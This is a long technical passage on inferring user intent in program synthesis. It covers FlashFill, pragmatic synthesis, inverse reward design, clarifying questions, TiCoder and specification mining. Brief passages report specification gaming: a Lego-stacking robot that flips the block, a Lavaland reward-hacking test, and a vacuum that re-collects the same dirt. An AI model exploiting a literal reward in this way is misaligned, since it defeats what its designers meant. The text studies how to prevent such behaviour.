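FlashFill also has to represent the different ways of cutting the output into pieces. "Mr. Roger" has nine characters, so there are 256 ways to cut it. FlashFill uses a graph with ten points: the beginning, the end and the eight gaps between characters. An arrow runs from each point to every later one, and each of the 45 arrows carries a list of every expression that produces the characters it spans. Any route from the beginning to the end, with one expression picked from each arrow along the way, is a program that fits the example.

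### Simple programs and likely programs

The traditional way to choose from such a set is to prefer simple programs. In the language of probability,

$$\Pr(P \mid E) \;\propto\; \Pr(P)\cdot[\,P \text{ fits } E\,],$$

where the bracket is 1 if the program fits the examples and 0 otherwise. $\Pr(P)$ is the *prior*, which states how plausible the program is before anyone has seen an example. A *simplicity prior* makes it smaller for longer programs. Ouyang (2018), in *Bayesian Inference of Regular Expressions from Human-Generated Example Strings*, used one in which each additional ordinary character made a regular expression 5,000 times less probable. This all but excludes expressions that simply list the examples one after another.

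But the simplest program is sometimes useless. *The Usability of Pragmatic Communication in Regular Expression Synthesis* (Vaithilingam, Pu and Glassman, 2023) uses regular expressions for strings of 0s and 1s. The shortest one that fits any set of matching strings is `[01]*`, which matches every string, so a synthesizer that always returned the shortest expression would return `[01]*` whatever matching strings the user supplied.

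Patching the definition of simplicity tends to move the problem elsewhere. Suppose a user gives the input "Richard Feynman" and the output "Mr Feynman". One very simple program prints "Mr Feynman" for every input, so designers penalize fixed strings. *Program Synthesis with Pragmatic Communication* (Pu, Ellis and colleagues, 2020) describes a system with such a penalty. Its program avoided the fixed "r" by taking the letter from "Richard", so it printed "Ms Wolfram" for "Stephen Wolfram".

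A rule that very short pieces are probably fixed strings would repair this case and the "Mr. Roger" one, but it would fail on another example from Singh and Gulwani. In that example, a user wanted to turn "Mark Sipser" into "M.Sipser" and "Louis Johnson" into "L.Johnson". The "M" has to come from the input, but the rule would treat it as fixed and turn "Louis Johnson" into "M.Johnson".

Singh and Gulwani therefore had a computer learn the ranking from real tasks. Each program's score is a weighted sum of *features*. For a piece of output, these include its length, whether the neighbouring pieces are fixed strings, whether it is a capital letter and how often people use the expression that extracts it. Training adjusts the weights so that at least one correct program scores higher than every incorrect one. The order of the rest doesn't matter, because FlashFill needs only one program that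 gives the right outputs. It finds the top-scoring program without listing them all, by searching the graph with a method much like the one that finds the shortest route on a road map.

On more than 175 tasks from the Excel team and help forums, the learned ranking needed an average of 1.48 examples, compared with 4.17 for a hand-written ranking that put simple programs first. A single example was enough for 74% of the tasks. Singh and Gulwani say the ranking played a pivotal role in making FlashFill usable for millions of people.

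A learned ranking captures what people usually want, which may not be what this user wants. In French, "M." is short for "Monsieur", so a French user who typed "M.Sipser" might want the same M in front of every surname. A ranking trained on other users' habits would give Louis Johnson an L instead. Both kinds of user would type the same example, so no ranking can serve both without a second example. Ranking changes which member of $S_E$ the synthesizer returns, but not the size of $S_E$.

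### Why the user chose these examples

The rankings so far treat the examples as facts to fit. But the user selected them, usually to communicate something, so the choice also carries information. Linguists call the study of this kind of inference *pragmatics*. If a professor tells a student that she liked "some parts" of his paper, he concludes that she disliked others, because otherwise she would have said she liked it all.

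*Pragmatic synthesis* applies the same reasoning to examples. It uses a chain of three simple models, which come from computational linguistics. The *literal listener* $L_0$ is a synthesizer with no preferences. Given an example $e$, it spreads its belief evenly over the programs that fit:

$$L_0(P \mid e) = \frac{[\,P \text{ fits } e\,]}{\text{number of programs that fit } e}.$$

The *speaker* $S_1$ is a model of the user. It has a program in mind and tends to choose examples from which the literal listener would recover that program:

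$$S_1(e \mid P) = \frac{L_0(P \mid e)}{\sum_{e'} L_0(P \mid e')}.$$

The *pragmatic listener* $L_1$ is the improved synthesizer. It looks for the program that would have led this speaker to choose this example. With equal priors,

$$L_1(P \mid e) = \frac{S_1(e \mid P)}{\sum_{P'} S_1(e \mid P')}.$$

In this example, there are only two programs. One accepts strings of one or more a's, and the other accepts strings of two or more. The user can give either "a" or "aa" as an example of a string to accept. The table shows every probability.

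| Model | Program | Example "a" | Example "aa" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal listener | One or more | 1 | 1/2 |
| Literal listener | Two or more | 0 | 1/2 |
| Speaker | One or more | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Speaker | Two or more | 0 | 1 |
| Pragmatic listener | One or more | 1 | 1/4 |
| Pragmatic listener | Two or more | 0 | 3/4 |

The string "aa" fits both programs, so the literal listener gives each of them a probability of 1/2. A speaker who means "one or more" could use either string. The literal listener would assign the intended program a probability of 1 after "a" and 1/2 after "aa". The speaker chooses between the strings in proportion to these values, so they use "a" with probability 2/3 and "aa" with probability 1/3. A speaker who means "two or more" has to use "aa". On seeing "aa", the pragmatic listener compares 1/3 with 1 and gives "two or more" a probability of 3/4. The listener favors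 "two or more" because a user who meant "one or more" would probably have typed "a".

A preference for the more general program does much worse here. Every string that fits "two or more" also fits "one or more", so a synthesizer that ranks "one or more" higher will return it no matter how many accepted strings the user gives. The user can get "two or more" only by giving a string to reject. With the pragmatic listener, the user can convey each program with an example.

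The figure of 3/4 depends on the model of the user. A user who picked randomly between the strings that fit would type "aa" half the time when they meant "one or more", and the right probability for "two or more" would be 2/3. Other users might think "aa" illustrates "one or more" better, since it shows that repetition is allowed. If they typed it 80% of the time, the right probability would be only 5/9. The pragmatic listener would still assign a probability of 3/4, which is too high in both cases.

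### Ouyang's project

In the mid-2010s, Long Ouyang, whose letter-A example opened the discussion of intent, proposed building such a synthesizer as a contribution to AI safety. The Future of Life Institute's grant record, *Democratizing Programming*, lists the amount as $99,750. According to Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Long Ouyang*, donations from Elon Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project funded the grant.

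The project aimed for *validity*, the quality that validation checks for. In *Valid programming with pragmatic program synthesis*, Ouyang illustrated a lack of validity with a vacuum cleaner that is told to clean up as much dirt as possible, and repeatedly picks up the same patch of dirt and puts it down again. Kumar reports that Ouyang expected AI systems to take more and more instructions from people, and thought it important that they understand what people mean as well as what they say.

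Ouyang began by collecting data on how people teach. In one experiment, people with little or no programming experience gave examples of strings that a rule should accept or reject. They often used near misses, such as pairing an accepted "[qwerty]" with a rejected "qwerty]" to show that both brackets are necessary. The speaker model assumes this kind of good teaching.

Others chose poor examples. One person tried to convey "ends in s" with the single string "tjbuss", and another gave only "dogs" as a match and "cat" as a non-match. The data Ouyang used for the 2018 study had about 30 sets of examples for each of four rules, and human learners recovered the intended rule only 48% of the time.

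The 2018 study also describes a synthesizer that is not yet pragmatic. Besides using a simplicity prior, it scored how well each regular expression explains the accepted strings by how often the expression would produce them if it generated strings at random. Under this rule, the string "abababab" fits both "ab, repeated" and "any mixture of a's and b's", but is better evidence for the first. The rule corresponds to the user who picks at random in the example with two programs.

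The synthesizer's top ten answers included the intended expression 92% of the time when most people could work out the rule from the examples, and 80% of the time when most people couldn't. The comparison favors the synthesizer, because people had a much wider range of rules to consider, such as "the string has to be a mammal".

The synthesizer failed badly on one set of five examples that taught the bracket rule through near misses. It ranked the rule 31st, with a probability of 0.001, while 90% of the people who saw the same examples found it. Ouyang attributes this to people recognizing that the examples were meant to teach, an assumption that was not built into the synthesizer.

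Ouyang later pursued the same goal by other means. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 trained to do what the user intends. People compared the model's answers, and their preferences served as the reward. They preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. A pragmatic synthesizer works out a helpful answer from a theory of how people choose examples, whereas InstructGPT had no explicit theory of this kind and learned from people's judgements of its answers.

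### Tests with users

Pu and colleagues built a pragmatic synthesizer for a small drawing task. Each program filled a seven-by-seven grid with a pattern of coloured chickens and pigs on a background of pebbles, and the programs could draw 17,976 different patterns. Each example specified the contents of one square. Because a user normally gives several examples, the speaker model chooses them one at a time, taking the earlier ones into account.

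Forty-eight people recruited online had to get two "robots", the literal listener and the pragmatic one, to reproduce ten patterns each, using as few symbols as they could. After each symbol, the robot displayed its best guess. People needed 2.8 fewer symbols per pattern on average with the pragmatic robot, and 77% found it easier to work with. Several said they could show it the corners of a pattern and it would infer the size. With the literal robot, they had to place pebbles outside the pattern to mark where it ended.

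The participants had no instructions on how the pragmatic robot reasoned, yet they did about as well with it as the idealized speaker it was designed for. With the literal robot, they did significantly worse than that speaker. Pu and colleagues infer that people naturally expect a listener to be pragmatic and struggle when it isn't.

The literal robot was a weak baseline because it did not favour any of the programs that fit over the others. In a simulation, Pu and colleagues also tried a synthesizer with a hand-written prior that favoured patterns with few animals. It needed 3.80 examples on average, compared with 3.34 for the pragmatic synthesizer. The examples came from the idealized speaker, which should have suited the pragmatic synthesizer best. A sensible prior might therefore have given people much of the same benefit, but someone would have to work out a new one for each kind of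 task. The pragmatic method avoids that work.

Vaithilingam and colleagues tested the method on 350 regular expressions for strings of 0s and 1s. Each of their 30 participants, mostly graduate students, tried to convey four expressions to a pragmatic synthesizer and the same four to a literal one, without knowing which was which. Half could give only strings the expression should match, while the other half could also give strings it should not match.

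| Examples allowed | Conveyed to pragmatic synthesizer | Conveyed to literal synthesizer |
|---|---|---|
| Matching strings only | 57 of 60 | 29 of 60 |
| Matching and non-matching strings | 59 of 60 | 58 of 60 |

When participants gave only matching strings, the pragmatic synthesizer did far better than the literal one. In nearly a quarter of the tasks with the literal synthesizer, participants used up every possible matching string and still failed. Allowing non-matching strings as well solved this problem and made the success rates almost equal. The pragmatic synthesizer still needed fewer examples. Across both groups, its median was two per task, compared with five for the literal one. It also saved participants some effort, because several found non-matching strings harder to think of.

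Five participants blamed themselves when the literal synthesizer repeatedly failed to find the intended expression, but all five conveyed the same expression to the pragmatic synthesizer. Six participants wanted to enter an example again, in some cases to emphasize it. Repetition would make sense to a human listener, but it has no effect on a program that only checks whether expressions fit the examples.

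The method takes a lot of computation because it covers every program and every example. *Amortizing Pragmatic Program Synthesis with Rankings* (2023) describes a way to condense the results into a single fixed ranking of all programs. In a replay of the participants' examples from the regular-expression study, the ranking did nearly as well as the full calculation and was about as fast as the literal synthesizer.

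The example with two programs helps explain why a fixed ranking can work. If a synthesizer ranks "two or more" above "one or more" and always returns the highest-ranked program that fits, it returns "two or more" for the string "aa" and "one or more" for the string "a", which "two or more" doesn't accept. The useful ranking here puts the more specific program first, while a preference for short expressions would put `[01]*` at the top.

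In all these experiments, the intended program was on a short list that the synthesizer already had. *Generating Pragmatic Examples to Train Neural Program Synthesizers* (Vaduguru, Fried and Pu, 2023) studied realistic regular expressions, which are too numerous to list. It used two small language models, one to propose examples for a given expression and the other to propose expressions for given examples. For each expression, the researchers sampled proposals from both models, applied the speaker formula to the sample, and kept the most informative example. They trained both models on the results and repeated the process for five rounds.

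Eleven people then had up to ten turns to convey each expression, with one example per turn. The table shows the share of expressions each model identified.

| Model | Identified within ten turns |
|---|---|
| Trained on random examples | 43% |
| Further trained on examples that people wrote for 400 expressions | 59% |
| Further trained on examples the speaker formula selected | 66% |

The last two figures are within each other's margin of error, so the generated examples were about as useful as human ones, and cheaper. GPT-3.5 identified only 7%, but it was tested on replayed examples that users had chosen in response to other models' guesses. It is also an old model, so its result is weak evidence about today's language models.

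One case closely resembles the two-program example. A user wanted a 4 followed by at least two A's, and gave as an example a 4 followed by a long row of A's. The model trained on random examples guessed "at least one A", while the pragmatically trained model guessed "at least two". Vaduguru and colleagues explain that a user who wanted to allow "4A" would have given it as an example. That accounts for why the second model rejected "at least one", but the same argument would count against "at least two" if "at least three" were a serious possibility. The model's expectations about which expressions are common probably helped too.

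### Inverse reward design

A reward function is also something a person writes to convey what they want. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a robot should treat it as evidence about the designer's intent rather than as its definition.

In their example, an engineer named Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass where possible. She imagines ground made up of grass and dirt, and writes a reward that works well there. She never thinks of lava, so her reward doesn't penalise it, and a robot that takes the reward literally may drive straight through it. A reward with a heavy penalty for lava would have led to the same behaviour on grass and dirt, so the missing penalty is no evidence that she considers lava safe.

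To make this precise, let $\phi(\xi)$ list the features of a path $\xi$, such as how many squares of grass it crosses, and let the weights $w$ say how many points each feature is worth. The reward for a path is $w^\top\phi(\xi)$, the sum of the features times their weights. Alice's true weights are $w^*$, but she writes the proxy weights $\tilde{w}$, with the training environment $\tilde{M}$ in mind. Let $\tilde{\phi}$ be the average features of the paths a robot would take in $\tilde{M}$ if it followed $\tilde{w}$. The model of Alice is

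$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*, \tilde{M}) \;\propto\; \exp\!\big(\beta\, w^{*\top}\tilde{\phi}\big).$$

She is more likely to write a reward if it leads to behaviour in the training environment that is good by her true standards. The number $\beta$ expresses how skilled she is. If one proxy would earn a point more than another, she is $e^{\beta}$ times as likely to write it, which is 2.7 times for $\beta = 1$ and 148 times for $\beta = 5$. The robot then reasons backwards from the reward she wrote to the one she meant:

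$$P(w^* = w \mid \tilde{w}, \tilde{M}) \;\propto\; \frac{\exp\!\big(\beta\, w^\top\tilde{\phi}\big)}{\tilde{Z}(w)}\,P(w).$$

Here $P(w)$ is the prior, and $\tilde{Z}(w)$ sums the same exponential over all the rewards Alice could have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note the parallel with pragmatics. Alice is the speaker, her reward is the example, and the robot is the pragmatic listener. $\tilde{Z}(w)$ corresponds to the sum over alternative examples in the speaker's formula.

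The formula handles lava correctly. The training environment contains no lava, so every path there crosses zero lava squares, whichever reward Alice writes. The weight on lava therefore has no effect on $w^\top\tilde{\phi}$ or $\tilde{Z}(w)$. If the prior treats the weights as independent, seeing the reward does not change the robot's beliefs about lava.

The robot still needs a way to act on this uncertainty. Suppose a direct route crosses one square of lava, a detour loses 4 points, and the robot considers lava weights of −10, 0 and 10 equally likely. The average weight is 0, so a robot that maximizes its expected reward drives through the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot choose the path that does best under the worst of the weights it considers possible. In the worst case the direct route loses 10 points and the detour loses only 4, so the robot takes the detour.

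*Inverse Reward Design* tested its method in a simulated grid called Lavaland. In one version, which imitated reward hacking, the robot had two sensors that always agreed in training, but in the test some squares looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other. A robot that maximized the reward as written could head for these squares. A robot using inverse reward design could not determine which sensor the designer had meant it to rely on, so it went to a target on which both agreed.

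In a harder version, the designer had no separate feature for lava, and the robot received 50 numbers describing each square. The method still avoided lava when the reward was a direct function of those numbers. It did much worse when the reward depended on the output of a classifier that sorted each square into grass, dirt or target. The robot then had to explain behaviour based on the classifier's labels using a weighted sum of the original numbers, but the labels are not such a sum. No human designers took part in these tests. The researchers chose the proxy rewards or drew them at random.

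A robot cautious enough to avoid whatever its designer left out will avoid a pot of gold as readily as lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that using the uncertainty to ask the designer further questions would remedy this.

Like the speaker model, the method is only as reliable as its assumptions about the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that they used one simple model of the designer's errors, with no allowance for systematic bias. They also assumed that the true reward was a weighted sum of the given features. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) drops that restriction but still assumes that the designer chose a proxy that works well in training.

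Inverse reward design also requires the robot to know $\tilde{M}$, the situations the designer had in mind. Suppose the robot wrongly believes that Alice tested her reward on ground with lava, where that reward would have led the robot straight across it. Using the same formula, the robot would then take her silence about lava as a sign that she doesn't mind it, and a higher $\beta$ would make the robot more confident of the mistake. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) also treats the written reward as a random quantity that depends on the true one, but it assumes only that the written reward is independent of the agent's actual environment, given the true reward.

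A reward that already fails in training causes a different problem. The robot arm in the Lego task learned to flip the block in the same environment its designers had built the reward for. Inverse reward design assumes that behaviour which scores well in that environment is probably what the designers wanted, so it would count the flip as evidence of their intent. In principle the formula could avoid this, because $\tilde{\phi}$ is supposed to describe the behaviour the designer *expects* from the robot. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the designer expects nearly optimal behaviour. The Lego designers expected stacking, and the robot could not infer that from the reward they wrote.

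## Asking the user to settle ambiguity

The Lego robot's designers could have caught its mistake by answering a single question. If they had watched a video of the arm flipping the block and another of it stacking the blocks, they would have known at once which they wanted. Program synthesizers can present similar questions to their users, and there is a systematic way to find useful ones.

### Distinguishing inputs

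Jha, Gulwani and colleagues (2010), in *Oracle-Guided Component-Based Program Synthesis*, used distinguishing inputs, on which two programs disagree although both fit everything the user has said so far, to synthesize short programs without loops. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Find a program $P$ that fits all the answers so far.
2. Search for a second program $P'$ that also fits them, and an input $x$ on which $P$ and $P'$ differ.
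3. If there is no such pair, return $P$.
4. Otherwise ask for the right output on $x$, add the answer to the examples and go back to step 1.

Each answer eliminates $P$ or $P'$, or both if neither gives the right output. The user's answers can therefore eliminate programs that satisfy the written specification but not the user's intent. The verifier in the counterexample loop can't do this, because it checks programs only against the specification.

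When the procedure stops, all the remaining programs give the same output on every input. If the search space contains the program the user wants and every answer is right, that program is never eliminated, so the returned program behaves the same way as the wanted one. If there are finitely many candidates, the procedure always stops.

A small language from Ji, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Question Selection for Interactive Program Synthesis*, shows why both conditions matter. A program in this language can return 0, $x$ or $y$, or it can compare two of these values once and return $x$ or $y$ depending on the result. Only nine different behaviours are possible. Suppose the user wants the larger of two numbers. Three questions are enough:

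| Input $(x, y)$ | User's answer | Behaviours left |
|---|---|---|
| (−1, 1) | 1 | 4 |
| (2, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| (1, 2) | 2 | 1 |

Now suppose the user wants the larger number, but never less than 0. No program in the language does this. The user would correctly give the same three answers, and the system would return the same program, which is wrong whenever both numbers are negative. No other program in the language fits the answers, so the system has no further question to ask.

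A wrong answer can do as much harm. If the user carelessly answers 1 to the last question, the system rules out the maximum function and returns "if $0 \le x$ then $x$ else $y$".

### Choosing the question

Any distinguishing input makes progress, but some eliminate far more programs than others. If an answer $a$ has probability $p_a$, the expected information from a question, in bits, is

$$H = -\sum_a p_a \log_2 p_a.$$

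Suppose eight programs are equally likely. A question that splits them 4:4 yields 1 bit of information, while one that splits them 7:1 yields only 0.54 on average. Identifying one program out of eight takes 3 bits, so three questions suffice if each halves the set. Testing one program at a time takes 4.4 questions on average and seven at worst. A question with more than two possible answers can yield more than 1 bit. If all eight programs give different outputs on some input, asking the user for the correct output identifies the right program in one question.

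Ji and colleagues prove that finding the best overall plan of questions is NP-hard, which means that no known method does it efficiently in general. They therefore choose one question at a time, using the rule

$$q^* = \arg\min_q \max_a\, w(q, a),$$

where $w(q,a)$ is the total probability of the programs that would remain if the user gave answer $a$ to question $q$. The rule picks the question whose least helpful answer leaves the least behind. For the nine programs above, $(-1, 1)$ is one of the best first questions, because every possible answer eliminates at least five.

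Even for those nine programs, applying the rule by brute force would take $9 \times 2^{96}$ steps with 32-bit numbers. Ji and colleagues' first algorithm, SampleSy, instead draws a random sample of the programs that still fit and uses a solver to find the input that best divides the sample. It draws more samples while the user thinks. A sample of 20 programs worked nearly as well as one of 5,000.

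Their second algorithm, EpsSy, asks fewer questions by accepting a small risk of error. It stops when one behaviour is much more likely than all the others, or when its best guess has passed several questions chosen to refute it. The table shows the average number of questions each method needed.

| Method | 16 program-repair tasks | 150 spreadsheet tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Random distinguishing inputs | 13.0 | 4.1 |
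| SampleSy | 7.4 | 3.5 |
| EpsSy | 6.5 | 2.9 |

EpsSy returned a wrong program in 0.6% of runs. Careful selection helped most on the repair tasks, which needed the most questions.

The spreadsheet figures look low for tasks that typically had about $4 \times 10^{25}$ candidate programs, which would take about 85 yes-or-no questions to tell apart. Each answer here is a whole string, though, so it can eliminate many programs at once. The system also had to separate programs only on the inputs in the task's own data, 46 on average. It treated two programs that agreed on all of those inputs as the same, even if they would differ on data the user adds later.

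A simulator that never made mistakes answered all these questions, so the experiment measured how many questions a perfect user would need to answer.

### Spreadsheet and text-extraction users

If the system doesn't ask questions, users have to find errors themselves. John Walkenbach, who writes books about Excel, warned that many FlashFill users would look at a few filled cells and assume the rest were right. *Interactive Program Synthesis* (Le, Raza and colleagues, 2017) describes a version of FlashFill that picks out doubtful rows and asks the user about them.

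The system samples 2,000 programs that fit the examples and groups them by their output on each row. It then scores each question by the rank of the best program that would remain after the least favourable answer. A question scores well only if every answer leaves at least one plausible program. A question that splits the programs evenly into sensible and far-fetched ones therefore scores badly, because the user's answer is easy to predict. If no question scores above a fixed threshold, the system stops asking.

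Le and colleagues tested this on 457 tasks, again with simulated users. Only two tasks ended with a wrong program. The system asked at least one unnecessary question on about a quarter of the tasks, but never more than four. Compared with a user who reads down the column until the first error, the system's user had fewer rows to check on 113 tasks, more on 71 and the same number on 273. The saving is modest, but it is measured against a user who never overlooks an error, and Walkenbach warned about people who do.

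Two years earlier, Mayer, Soares and colleagues had tested clarifying questions on real people in *User Interaction Models for Disambiguation in Programming by Example*. Participants extracted data from three text files by highlighting examples of what they wanted, using a different version of the tool for each file. The basic version offered only highlighting. Another also showed the program in plain English and let the user replace parts of it with alternatives. The third added questions, such as whether to extract "D. Richards" or "C. D. Richards" as an author's name.

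People made fewer errors with the questions than with highlighting alone ($p = 0.01$). The evidence that the program viewer reduced errors was weaker ($p = 0.06$), but the study found no significant difference in errors between the viewer and the questions. Neither feature changed how long people took.

The 29 people who finished the study preferred the questions to the program viewer. All but one had programming experience, yet only 13 opened the viewer, while 27 used the questions when they were available. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the questions 5.4 for usefulness and the viewer 4.2. Saying what should happen to a particular piece of text is apparently easier than working out whether a program is right.

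More than 50 other people started the study but left before finishing the last task. Mayer and colleagues counted the errors in any task these people had completed, but the ratings come only from those who stayed. The researchers also note that they could not prevent participants from getting tired. Even among those who stayed, answering questions did not increase trust in the finished program on new files, which is reasonable, since the questions concerned only the current file.

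### Tests as questions

For programs in a general-purpose language such as Python, a solver usually cannot find distinguishing inputs. *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) describes TiCoder, a system from Microsoft Research and two universities that has a language model propose them instead. The model writes candidate programs and tests from the user's request. TiCoder runs every test on every candidate and shows the user the test that splits the candidates most evenly between pass and fail. It scores each test by dividing the size of the smaller group by the size of the larger, so a 4:4 split scores 1 and a 7:1 split scores 1/7. The user says whether the test should pass, and TiCoder discards the candidates whose results contradict the answer.

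One request was for a function that recognizes "sequences of lowercase letters joined with an underscore". TiCoder might ask whether the function should accept "aa_bb_cc". A user who meant exactly two sequences would say no, which eliminates the programs that allow three. In an example from Lahiri, the request is to find the elements that two lists share. The user rejects one test, which makes clear that the result should not contain duplicates.

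Fakhoury and colleagues tested the idea on 15 programmers, some of them PhD students and some from industry. Each did three tasks, and in each task had to find the one correct program among five. GPT-3.5 had written the four faulty programs, and the researchers had added the correct one. Participants had no help on one task, judged two tests as right or wrong on another, and filled in the expected output of two tests on the third. TiCoder used their answers to remove candidates before showing them the rest.

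| Help from TiCoder | Correct | Time | Mental effort (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 328 seconds | 45 |
| User judges tests | 84% | 284 seconds | 28 |
| User supplies outputs | 64% | 254 seconds | 30 |

Judging tests roughly doubled the success rate. Supplying outputs also improved it, but not by a statistically significant amount. Neither kind of question made a statistically significant difference to time, but both clearly reduced the effort people reported. The conditions were favourable, because the researchers had chosen tasks for which the model wrote useful tests and had made sure that each test would catch one or two of the five programs.

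### Wrong answers and questions people cannot judge

One of the tasks was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. When a test gave 0 as the answer for [1, 2, 4, 6], everyone correctly agreed. When people had to supply the answer themselves, half said 0 and half said 3. Judging a proposed answer was easier than producing one, but Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people might not have noticed the mistake if the test had given 3.

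An error like this is serious because TiCoder discards every candidate that contradicts an answer, so a wrong answer eliminates every correct program. The user can then succeed only by rejecting all the programs that remain. The risk of a wrong answer grows with the number of questions. If a user answers each question correctly 95% of the time, independently, the chance that every answer is right is 70% after seven questions and 51% after 13. Asking fewer, better-chosen questions therefore improves accuracy as well as saving effort.

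A system can guard against wrong answers by treating each answer as evidence instead of as fact. It then lowers the probability of programs that disagree with the answer but doesn't discard them. With an error rate of 5%, a question that splits eight programs 4:4 yields 0.71 bits instead of 1. After three such questions, the program that matches every answer has a probability of 86%, and further questions can confirm it or shift the probability toward another. This takes more effort from the user, and it helps only with slips, because someone who has misunderstood the task will probably repeat the mistake.

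Some questions have a definite answer that the user cannot work out. Fakhoury and colleagues give the example of a user who has asked for a program to calculate primes, who is unlikely to know that the 100th prime is 541 and may guess. Other questions have no right answer, such as what a square-root function should return for −4 if the user never intends to give it negative numbers. TiCoder lets the user reply "undefined" in this case and then discards no candidate programs. Fakhoury and colleagues consider it essential that users can skip questions, since a forced guess can eliminate the right program.

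### When the system cannot list its alternatives

FlashFill's graph represents every program in its language that fits the examples, whereas TiCoder has only the candidates its language model generated. If no test distinguishes these candidates, the user knows they agree on those tests, but other programs that fit the request may still behave differently. If the model misreads the request the same way every time, the candidates all agree, and nothing prompts TiCoder to ask about the misreading.

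In their larger experiment, Fakhoury and colleagues had several models write 100 candidates for each of 427 short Python problems, and used the benchmark's own solution to answer TiCoder's questions. With a version of GPT-4, one question raised the share of problems solved from 67% to 82%, but four more raised it only to 84%. For 13% of the problems, none of the 100 candidates was right, so no question could have helped. Current models would write better candidates for problems this simple, but questions still can't help when all of a model's candidates are wrong.

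The model also has to generate the right question. *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022), which describes an earlier version of TiCoder, reports that on 13% of the problems in one collection, ten questions produced no test that matched the user's intent. Most problems needed far fewer questions, and the average was below two.

*CodeARC* (2025) tests how well language-model agents investigate an unknown program without a human involved. An agent sees a few inputs and outputs of a hidden function and can then run the function on any input it chooses. It can also submit its own program to a tool that searches for an input on which the two differ. The agent has to decide what to try without a list of the programs that still fit. But a user with a vague request has no function that gives the right output however many times it is run.

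Coding agents can also ask clarifying questions in ordinary language. Unlike distinguishing inputs, these questions can be about behaviour that no candidate has. In the nine-program example, an agent could have asked what should happen when both numbers are negative, and the user would have explained that the result must never be less than 0. However, the agent first has to notice that the request is ambiguous. If it writes only one program, it has nothing to compare that program with. It could write several, as TiCoder does, but this becomes slow when each version takes hours to build, and the versions may all share an assumption that the user would reject.

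The *preference queries* that developers use to train reward models are simpler. A person sees two of a model's answers and picks the better one, or ranks several answers, which gives a preference for every pair. The people who helped train InstructGPT ranked between four and nine answers at a time. A common way to learn from these choices is to assume that

$$\Pr(\text{person prefers } A \text{ to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}},$$

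where $r$ is the reward the model is supposed to learn. If $A$ deserves 3 points more than $B$, for example, the person should choose $A$ about 95% of the time. This allows for wrong answers, but it means that a choice never rules out a reward function completely. Nor is there a point at which all the remaining reward functions agree. Developers can train several reward models and ask about the answers on which they disagree most, but models trained on the same comparisons may share the same errors.

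A preference also conveys less than a corrected output. Someone choosing between 5 and 1,003 as the maximum of 2 and 3 will choose 5, but that choice doesn't show that the right answer is 3. The two answers usually come from the model being trained, so people can only choose among things it has already done. If the Lego robot had never stacked the blocks, its designers could have compared ways of flipping them, but they could not have picked a video of stacking.

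## Mining specifications from existing code and behaviour

Asking users questions takes up their time, and they don't always know the answers. When the software already exists, its code and behaviour are further evidence of what people wanted. *Specification mining* infers a specification from existing code, records of its execution, or its documentation. Few programmers write formal specifications, so a program that people have used for years may be the fullest record of its developers' intentions.

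Existing code also records its programmers' mistakes. A specification miner can observe what a program does, but can only infer which behaviour was intended. The mined specification may therefore include a common bug as a rule or forbid intended behaviour that is rare. Three methods from 2001 and 2002 separate intended behaviour from errors in different ways, and each relies on an assumption that can fail.

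### Daikon

Ernst, Cockrell and colleagues (2001), in *Dynamically Discovering Likely Program Invariants to Support Program Evolution*, describe Daikon, a tool that looks for *invariants*, statements that are true every time a program reaches a certain point. It works as follows:

1. Add code to the program that records the values of its variables at chosen points, such as the start and end of each procedure.
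2. Run the program on a set of tests.
3. At each point, fill in a list of templates with every suitable combination of variables. Templates include "$x$ is never 0", "$x$ lies between $a$ and $b$", "$y = ax + b$" and "this list is sorted".
4. Go through the recorded values and drop each candidate as soon as one run violates it.
5. Report the survivors that are unlikely to have survived by chance.

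The list had grown to 75 kinds of invariant by 2007 (Ernst, Perkins and colleagues, *The Daikon system for dynamic detection of likely invariants*).

For step 5, suppose the values of $x$ are spread evenly over 200 numbers, including 0. The chance that $s$ recorded values include no zero is $(1 - 1/200)^s$. After 100 values it is 61%, so the absence of zeros is weak evidence that $x$ is never 0. After 919 values it drops below 1%, the threshold in the 2001 experiments, and Daikon reports that $x$ is never 0. Ernst and colleagues recommend a much lower threshold for real use, because Daikon may check millions of candidates.

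This test guards against coincidence, but not against a biased set of runs. One example in the 2001 paper is a function that adds $y$ to a stored number. In every recorded call $y$ was 1, so the surviving invariants include that $y$ is always 1 and that the function adds 1. In the 2007 paper, Daikon reports that a stack (a list that programs add to and remove from at one end) never contains an empty reference. The stack would have accepted one, but the tests never added one. Ernst and colleagues consider such reports useful because they expose gaps in the tests. Used as a specification, though, this report would forbid a legitimate use of the stack.

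Daikon discards a candidate rule if any run violates it, without checking whether a bug caused the violation. This happened when two programmers used Daikon to help them extend `replace`, a 563-line program for substituting text. From reading the code, they expected one variable in a procedure always to be less than another, but Daikon reported only that it was less than or equal. The programmers looked up the runs in which the two were equal and found that the program was writing past the end of a 100-element array. Nobody seems to have noticed this bug before, although the program came with 5,542 tests.

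The faulty runs had weakened the mined specification, so it allowed the bug. The programmers found the bug only because they already expected the stronger rule. Ernst and colleagues then removed those runs and computed the invariants again.

### Learning the order of calls

Many rules are about the order in which a program does things. To accept connections over a network, for example, a program has to create a socket (its end of the connection), give it an address, start listening, accept each connection, and close everything afterwards. In 2002, Ammons, Bodík and Larus, in *Mining Specifications*, described how to learn such rules from *traces*, which are records of the calls a program makes:

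1. Run some programs and record each call with its inputs and results.
2. Link each call that creates or changes an object to the later calls that use it.
3. Around each call of a chosen kind, such as accepting a connection, extract a small set of linked calls, known as a *scenario*.
4. Give the objects standard names, so that scenarios involving different sockets look alike.
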